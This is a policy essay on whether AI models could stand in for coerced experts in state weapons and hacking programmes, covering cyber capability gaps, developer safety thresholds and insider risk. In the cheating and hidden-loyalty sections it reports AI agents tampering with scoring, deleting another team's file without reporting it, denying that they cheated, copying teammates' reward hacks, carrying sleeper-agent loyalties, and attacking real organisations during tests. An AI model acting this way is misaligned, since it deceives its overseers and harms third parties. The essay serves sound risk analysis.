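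Open models are further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same gap in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

Models only a few months apart can differ greatly in what they can do. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. On 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got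 those results. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed some of the gap since.

A state that runs an open model privately to hide from an AI company may make itself more visible to its targets if the model often fails, because repeated attempts give them more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of alerting the defenders, and the attacker keeps trying until one works. The attacker would alert them about 34% of the time if 10% of attempts succeed, but about 7% of the time if 65% do.

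Open models are already good enough for some jobs. Jaeho Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A government willing to attack in the short period before users receive an update would not need to rent access to a company's model.

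A state running its own model would still need computers. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so the model has to run on many specialised chips at once. A state under sanctions would have to smuggle the chips or rent time on them, and renting would again involve an outside company, which could see at least that somebody was using a lot of computing power. The China-linked group that ran its own model on hacked cloud computers avoided this, but risked the owners noticing.

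Building a national model gives a state the most control, but few states can afford one that comes close to the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. That rate comes from a 2024 study and may have changed, but if it continued, matching the leaders three years from now would cost 8 to 43 times as much as it does today. They also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. They think smaller countries can realistically run models on their own territory and under their own rules, but not train new ones at the leaders' pace.

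A state that builds its own AI model to depend less on missile engineers will depend on AI researchers instead, who can reveal secrets, emigrate or attract the attention of foreign intelligence services just as the engineers could.

By stealing a leading model's weights, a state would get a private copy without paying to train it, but the copy would not improve. If open models continue to match leading models at hacking six or seven months later, a stolen model's advantage in hacking would last about half a year, and the state would have to steal a newer model to stay ahead. The advantage would last longer if the state stole a model that the developer had not released.

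### Abilities that outsiders cannot rent

The measured gap between open and closed models includes only models the public can use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

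A foreign government cannot buy this ability. It could try to steal the models or the findings, or wait for open models to catch up. That might happen soon, and rivals know from the statement that there is something to find. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to adopt those standards fully in the first half of 2027. If enough others adopt them too, a rival that finds the weaknesses later may have little left to attack.

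The United States is in a different position because the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to its government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A country that hosts a leading developer can learn about such abilities months before anybody else, without paying to train a model itself.

Customers also get less capability than published tests suggest. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, whose designers had deliberately left no way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it anyway. But the institute had disabled their safeguards, and warned that the results do not show what the models would do in public use.

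### Checking AI's work

A refusal from a rented model is a nuisance, but a false success is more dangerous because the customer may not know about it. Claude invented results during the Chinese campaign of 2025, and many models also cheat by passing the test for success without doing the job.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat, either by tampering with the scoring or by overstepping a limit they should have respected. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

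A secretive state could run open models privately. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, although two closed models cheated even more. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models a government can normally use only where the company can monitor them. A government that wants privacy will therefore probably have to do more checking.

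Telling a model not to cheat usually reduces cheating but doesn't always eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts but solved only 26.1% honestly. An official who trusted the pass rate would expect to need 2.4 attempts for each real solution, but would actually need 3.8. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed, and an instruction not to cheat increased cheating in four models.

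Much of this cheating would not matter in espionage. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, which ruins a test, but a ministry's password is just as useful to a hacker who finds it online. A false pass does more harm in weapons work, because if an agent alters a simulation so that a faulty design seems to work, the engineers may not find out until they build it.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Captive experts may lie too, but a government can run the same AI task twenty times and compare the answers for very little money, which it cannot do with a captive.

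Comparing answers is a useful check only if their errors are independent. The Soviet Union trusted the design of the American plutonium bomb more because it came from two spies, Fuchs and Hall. Agreement between two copies of one model is much weaker confirmation, since they may share the same mistake. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A government that wants an independent second opinion would have to use models from different developers and keep them from seeing each other's work, and it would still want an expert to settle disagreements.

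### Hidden loyalties and unwanted attacks

AI could also betray a government on someone else's behalf. Forethought warns that a developer, official or foreign adversary could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it had a chance to act. Researchers have built demonstration models, called "sleeper agents", that conceal their goals in this way. There seems to be no public case of a model betraying a state, but the possibility must worry any government that runs its secret work on a rival's open-weight model. Dmitry Dokuchaev, the hacker whom the FSB allegedly forced into its service and later arrested for treason, could give away only what one officer knew, while a compromised model might be working on every project at once.

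A model secretly designed to serve someone else would have trouble contacting them from isolated computers. It could still do damage by giving subtly wrong answers, and a government without good experts would be the least likely to notice. Isolation is also impractical for hacking, which needs a connection to the outside world.

Even a loyal model can expose a secret operation by doing more than its operators want. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, in what the company thought was an isolated test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to InternetUA, the models were looking for the answers to the test. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute.

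Woodward and Rogoyski object to descriptions of the Hugging Face models as having gone rogue. They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they point out that any organisation can learn to contain its models better. This seems right, but a containment failure would be harder for a secret service to handle than for OpenAI, which could admit the break-in publicly and help the victim. If a government's AI agent attacks a company it was never meant to target, foreign investigators have another break-in to examine, and the victim may have better security than the original target.

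### Attribution and deniability

A government takes less risk in spying if nobody can prove it was responsible. Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyber attacks harder to detect and punish, partly because the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of them. The best accounts of state hackers using AI have come from American developers that examined their own records. When hackers switch to a Chinese open-weight model, outsiders lose that evidence.

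One of Lee's examples is an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not tell which model had run it. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source.

Detecting an attack is a separate problem from attributing it, and AI may make detection easier. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to spot. Attacks by newer models may well be harder to detect.

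Attribution becomes harder if more people can carry out a sophisticated attack. Suppose ten groups can carry one out and eight of them work for governments. If every group is equally likely to attack, there is an 80% chance that a government did it. If AI brings thirty criminal groups up to the same level, the chance falls to 20%, and a government's denial becomes more believable. But besides an attacker's skill, investigators look at the servers it used, its choice of victims and its habits from earlier operations. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 identified Chinese state-affiliated groups that had more than doubled their attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open-source models. CrowdStrike identified Vapor Panda even though it used a DeepSeek model.

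Hackers have also evaded the authorities for years without AI. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor group that had been running since May 2018. The group's clients included China's security ministry and its army, and its target list included NASA and the US Senate. People had built the group's scanning system, and its machines reported to central domains that investigators could trace and seize. AI agents would also need servers, which somebody would have to rent or break into.

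Better attribution does not guarantee punishment. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2025, up from 2.4 million a year earlier. When Lee visited in July 2026, people in almost every meeting mentioned the 2.4 million figure, but without much alarm. Lee describes the government's response as slow. Better proof of China's role would probably not have changed this, because Taiwan already treats these attacks as Chinese.

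AI's advantage for a weapons programme is that it leaves fewer witnesses. Vyacheslav Danilenko's years in Iran left a trail for inspectors and journalists, who could still question him afterwards. They couldn't trace a model on a private computer through travel records or former colleagues. But people and companies still have to machine the centrifuge parts and buy the chemicals, and foreign intelligence services can watch them.

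## How rare coercion is and what that means for threat models

The best figures on coercion come from studies of Americans caught spying. Herbig worked out the motives of 209 of them from published sources:

| When the spying began | People | Coercion was the only or main motive | Coercion played some part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 |

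In Fischer's earlier count, coercion played a part for 7 of 143 people, or about 5%. Six of them were among the 30 people whom foreign intelligence services had recruited, and one was among the 25 whom family or friends had recruited. Coercion played no part for the 88 volunteers. Herbig's figure for coercion of any strength is 11 of 209, also about 5%. The two counts cover many of the same people, so they should agree.

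The higher rate is more relevant to a state that wants a particular expert, because it can't wait for that person to volunteer. It is hard to say whether this rate has fallen, because only about 16 people in Herbig's most recent group were recruited by a foreign intelligence service. If both of the recent cases involving some coercion were among those 16, the rate would be one in eight, compared with one in five in Fischer's count. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

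### Why coercion declined

Herbig thinks that foreign intelligence services lost their two most common ways of applying pressure. They could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the threat of revealing that someone was gay became less frightening as American law and attitudes changed.

Neither explanation fits the figures very well. Coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among people who began spying in the 1980s, and nearly all of them began before the Wall fell. Fischer also reports that homosexuality was not known to have been a significant factor in any of the 148 cases, although the sexual orientation of 36 of the offenders was unknown. Security officers may have overestimated how common blackmail was.

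A simpler explanation for the 1980s is that more people were offering to spy for money, so intelligence services had less reason to threaten anyone. Money was the only or main motive for 30 of the 68 people in Herbig's first group and 47 of the 74 in the second.

Friendship also became more important. A wish to please someone, such as a relative, a lover or a handler (the intelligence officer who manages a spy), helped motivate 6 people in the first group, 12 in the second and 22 in the third. Herbig quotes a CIA study that describes good handling as a way to "stabilize and reassure the spy". Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, wrote "I hate silence" to his handlers when they failed to reply, which a blackmailed man would probably not have done.

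### What the counts leave out

Herbig and Fischer counted Americans who got caught, most of whom passed on information, or tried to, while keeping their ordinary jobs. Neither count covers people whom a government forces to work inside its own borders. A foreign government could not easily lock up an engineer in the United States, but it can lock up its own engineers.

Even for Americans, the counts could be wrong in either direction. They leave out people who gave in to threats and never got caught, as well as people who refused and reported the threat, and so committed no crime. But a spy on trial has good reason to claim he was forced. Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest and calls the ranking of their motives a subjective judgement.

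### Russian hackers

The best-reported examples of governments threatening technical experts at home are Russian. In *‘It’s our time to serve the Motherland’*, a 2018 article for the news outlet Meduza, Turovsky reported that Russian intelligence agencies regularly recruit criminal hackers. Some are willing, and others face prosecution if they refuse. According to his sources, the agencies employ few technical experts and prefer to supervise freelancers, whom they find on hacking forums and through criminal cases. The agencies apparently often hide these hackers in safe houses so that the Interior Ministry's cybercrime police do not catch them.

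*Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals* (Maurer, 2018) gives an older example from Oleg Gordievsky, a former head of the KGB's London office. Gordievsky said in 1998 that the authorities had caught an acquaintance of his committing a cybercrime and had offered him a choice between prison and cooperation with the FSB, and the man cooperated.

In the Yahoo break-in, which Dmitry Dokuchaev allegedly helped to direct, the FSB officers treated their two hackers differently depending on where they lived. Alexsey Belan escaped to Russia after he was arrested in Europe in 2013. The Russian government refused to arrest him, and according to the American indictment, the officers taught him how to avoid foreign police and ignored the money he made from Yahoo's users on the side. Karim Baratov lived in Canada, where the FSB could neither protect nor imprison him, so the officers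 paid him about $100 for each account he broke into.

Belan's position was somewhere between coercion and a favour. He was safe only as long as the Russian government chose to protect him, but he was also making money, and the prosecutors who wanted him in prison were American. A hacker in that position has a reason to do good work, which a captive engineer might not have. This may be why the FSB could get useful work from people it had some power over.

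Russia had plenty of willing hackers. Maurer describes a region with many more skilled programmers than good legal jobs, where a cybersecurity post in the Ukrainian government paid around $3,000 a year. Some hackers worked for free. During the 2008 war with Georgia, about 30 regulars on a Russian forum, most of them credit card thieves, organised attacks on Georgian government websites. The agencies seem to have used threats anyway because threatening a hacker took little effort when the police already had evidence of a real crime. So a state may coerce experts even when it could find willing ones.

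Nobody knows how common such coercion is. Turovsky relies heavily on anonymous hackers, who might prefer to say the state had forced them. In his most concrete case, from July 2018, a court in Belgorod granted the FSB's request to drop charges against a man accused of 545 cyber attacks on the agency. The man had probably agreed to help, but the dismissal does not prove it.

### Detention, exit bans and relatives

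Two Iranian scientists have said they went to prison for refusing to cooperate. Omid Kokabee was studying laser physics at the University of Texas when he was arrested on a visit home in 2011. He was sentenced to ten years for working with a hostile government, and wrote from prison that he had turned down several requests to do military research. Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, was arrested in Iran in 2016 and sentenced to death the following year. He wrote that he had refused to spy on European countries. Iran accused him of helping Israel kill its nuclear scientists, which he denies.

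If both accounts are true, Iran tried to coerce two experts and got nothing from either. But such cases probably make coercion look less effective than it is, because an expert who refuses may write letters from prison and attract campaigns on his behalf, while one who gives in may never tell anyone.

A government can also stop experts from leaving the country. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Experts who cannot leave would find it harder to refuse a later government request, although holding their passports doesn't force them to work, and DeepSeek's staff may be happy there.

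Pressure through relatives also continued after the Cold War. In August 2024 American prosecutors charged Yuanjun Tang, a Chinese dissident living in New York, with reporting on other dissidents to China's Ministry of State Security. They said he had wanted to see his ageing family in China. Like most people in Herbig's study, he supplied information rather than months of technical work.

North Korea's thousands of closely watched IT workers are the largest exception to the claim that coerced technical work is rare. No count of coerced experts includes them, because analysts usually describe them as a sanctions or fraud problem. Coercion is rare only if one counts just the named individuals whom a state has seized for a particular project.

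### Three explanations for so few cases

We can use Bayes' rule to compare the three explanations raised earlier for why so few cases of coerced weapons or cyber work are known. The rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and it treats the three explanations as the only ones:

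| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of few known cases if it is true | Probability after seeing few known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion works badly | 33% | 80% | 42% |
| Willing experts suffice | 33% | 80% | 42% |
| Coercion is common but hidden | 33% | 30% | 16% |

The third explanation becomes less likely because widespread coercion should have left more traces. The first two predict the evidence equally well, so they remain equally likely. Finding that known cases are even rarer than we thought would not favor one over the other.

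The 30% in the table depends on how well a state can keep coercion secret. Kidnapping foreigners is hard to hide indefinitely. In 1978 North Korean agents abducted the South Korean film director Shin Sang-ok, who made several films for Kim Jong Il before escaping in Vienna in 1986. In 2002, after years of denials, Kim admitted that his country had abducted 13 Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s. Forcing a citizen to work in a closed city at home is much easier to conceal. If hidden coercion were also 80% likely to leave few known cases, all three explanations would stay at 33%. The rarity of known cases is therefore decent evidence that states seldom kidnap foreign experts, but weak evidence about how they treat their own.

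How much AI would help a state depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a small state's weapons programme has a 10% chance of success without extra experts and a 40% chance with them, and AI would raise the chance to 45% in either case. If coercion works badly and the state cannot hire anyone, it has gone without extra experts, so AI adds 35 percentage points. If the state has enough willing experts, or is secretly getting good work from coerced ones, AI adds only five points. Weighted by the probabilities in the table, the expected gain is about 18 points.

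More evidence could change that estimate a lot. The most useful evidence would come from states that tried to hire experts and failed. If coercion works badly, these states should mostly have gone without. If states normally refrain from coercion because they have enough willing experts, these states should have turned to force. Suppose the chance of finding that such states had not used force is 70% if coercion works badly, 20% if willing experts normally suffice and 30% if coercion is common but hidden. Then the results would be:

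| What researchers find | Coercion works badly | Willing experts suffice | Common but hidden | Expected gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that failed to hire did not use force | 69% | 20% | 11% | 26 points |
| States that failed to hire did use force | 22% | 59% | 19% | 12 points |

The real cases are mixed. Libya could not find enough people to assemble its centrifuges, yet there is no public sign that it seized foreigners to do the work, which fits the first explanation. Iran hired Vyacheslav Danilenko and, if the physicist Kokabee is telling the truth, also tried to force him to help. Iraq hired Germans and tortured Hussain al-Shahristani. Some governments evidently try whatever is available. Different explanations can also be true in different places, with willing hackers common in Russia and coerced engineers unproductive in Iraq.

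Archives would help too, because investigators can learn how a government treated its scientists once it falls, as they did in Iraq after 2003. It would also help to know whether states that coerce experts do it again. The Soviet Union kept its prison design bureaus until around Stalin's death in 1953, which suggests that officials thought the bureaus were worthwhile, although the country also had many imprisoned engineers.

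### Whom AI developers have in mind

AI developers publish safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Each threshold involves an assumption about who might misuse the model. For biological weapons, the assumptions of three leading developers are:

| Developer and date of policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |
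| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | An expert creating a new threat, or AI doing all the work without people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None |

The lower thresholds are designed around novices rather than governments, which may already have trained biologists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* describes how several developers recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

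The higher threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is much more relevant to states. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of that small number, and its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A small state programme could easily be such a team.

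Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and thinks its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still apply. But a model that made an existing team twice as fast might help it significantly without replacing anyone, and so might cross the old threshold but not the new one. Most of the state hackers described earlier seem to use AI in that way.

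The new wording also doesn't specify how easily the team could have recruited the specialist, so the policy sets the same threshold for a rich government that already employs several such people and for a government that nobody wants to work for. A model that replaced one specialist would change little for the first, but it could make a programme possible for the second.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that there is credible evidence of secret state weapons programmes and compared the role AI could play in them to that of a team of world-class experts. The company thought the whole sequence, from a serious attempt through to use of the weapon, was highly unlikely but still a priority because of the possible damage.

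CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. If Weber is right about who they worked for, at least one state is using AI to help scientists it already has.

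Cyber thresholds depend less on who the attacker is. In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI set its "High" level at a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. That definition would cover use by a criminal gang as much as by a government. Anthropic's current policy sets no separate threshold for cyber attacks, although the company restricts what its models will do in cyber work.

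### Where the models of 2026 stand

Anthropic's best models have reached its lower biology threshold but not the higher one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace rare experts. Later that month it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

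The case of Mythos 5.2, released in November, is closer. Teams of experts used it for 16 hours on one of two test projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
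- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the teams did 15 days' work in two, so the model made them about seven times as fast. Their plans were still mostly impractical, and knowing which plans are practical is much of what a world-leading specialist would contribute. The model seems to save experts a lot of time, but not yet to replace the best of them.

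Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but doubts that this kind of test will reveal a sudden improvement before it happens. He also points out that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. A state might find a way around the model's weaknesses that the test teams missed, since it could spend months on the problem and the teams had only two days.

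OpenAI began treating its models as having reached its High level for biology in July 2025 and for cyber attacks in February 2026. Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyber attacks but had crossed none of Google's critical thresholds. Both companies have released much stronger models since.

The threshold that brings powerful states fully into Anthropic's policy is about AI research rather than weapons. A model meets it if it can replace all of the company's researchers, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level be able to show that neither users backed by "top-tier states" nor malicious insiders, including the developer's chief executive, could get significant help in causing a catastrophe.

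Anthropic did not treat this threshold as met in its system card for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. By Anthropic's own account, developers like it should now be planning for state-backed users and for insiders with the highest access. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to meet it alone.

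### Do not treat coerced expertise as free

Forcing experts to work takes effort and can fail, so AI could still help a state that is willing to do it. Assuming that coercion is effortless and reliable would make almost any AI model look harmless.

In the earlier example, the state's chance of success was 10% without extra experts, 40% with them and 45% with AI. If the state could always get good work by force, AI would add five percentage points. Suppose instead that coercion has only a 30% chance of getting good work from an expert. The state's chance of success without AI is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%, and AI adds 26 points. An analyst who assumed that coercion always works would miss about four fifths of AI's effect.

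Some states can coerce people with little difficulty. Russia can threaten a hacker who has already broken the law, and North Korea has thousands of workers who cannot easily refuse. If analysts leave coercion out entirely, they will overstate how much AI adds for these governments. They should include it where there is evidence that it works, and account for its drawbacks. It belongs in assessments of Russian cyber operations, but should get much less weight for a biological weapons programme in a country where nobody could check a captive's work.

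### Sort states by their shortage of experts

Analysts often rank states by hostility or wealth. To estimate what AI adds, they should also ask which experts a state lacks in each field and whether it could hire them. North Korea has nuclear weapons and excellent hackers but needs more people who can pass as Western professionals in a job interview, so AI that writes good English may help it more than AI that is good at physics.

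Covert programmes hide their staff, and even their own governments may not know how good those staff are. Outsiders therefore have to judge these shortages from indirect signs, such as where a country's students train, what its scientists publish and which foreigners it tries to recruit. These signs are rough, and secret programmes can mislead people who rely on them, but analysts already have to make similar guesses about money and materials.

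A more serious objection is that a state with plenty of experts may be more dangerous even if AI helps it less. Suppose AI raises a small state's chance of carrying out a damaging attack by 20 percentage points, and a great power's by two. If the great power's attack would do 50 times as much damage, AI adds five times as much expected harm through the great power as through the small state. Ranking states by their shortage of experts is useful for predicting which might gain a new ability, but not for deciding which is the greatest threat.

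### Keep insider risk in the model

As described earlier, AI gives states a new reason to recruit people who can reach the best models. Developers have not always planned for this. Anthropic's October 2024 security standard for models that could help with weapons was aimed at non-state attackers. Until May 2025, the only insider threat the standard excluded was from the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then excluded the threat from all insiders working for a state and all other sophisticated insiders.

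The number of people with special access can also be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the roughly 50,000 people Anthropic's suppliers had hired to rate its models. The suppliers vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many suppliers had no checks that could stop even its less sophisticated class of attacker. A state that could get one of its own people hired would not have needed to coerce anyone.

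Insiders at an AI company's customers are also a risk. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The application requirement keeps out a sanctioned weapons institute that applies under its own name. It also makes staff at approved laboratories and security companies more useful to a foreign government, and those organisations may be easier to infiltrate than Anthropic.

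One could object that the counts of spies show that coercion is rare, so guarding against it would waste AI companies' money and make their staff miserable. Suspicion would probably fall on employees with family abroad. Suppose 1,500 of a company's 5,000 employees have relatives abroad and a foreign government is pressuring two of them. Treating the whole group as suspects would wrong 1,498 people and might make the other two less willing to ask for help.

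Much of the protection works regardless of why someone might betray the company. If no one person can copy a model or switch off its safeguards, it matters less whether an employee has been bribed, threatened or flattered. Companies can also make it safe for staff to report threats. Unlike someone who has taken a bribe, someone under threat may want a way out, and will be more likely to come forward if they can do so without losing their job. This works less well when the threat is against relatives abroad, because an AI company in San Francisco can do very little to protect an employee's parents in Tehran.
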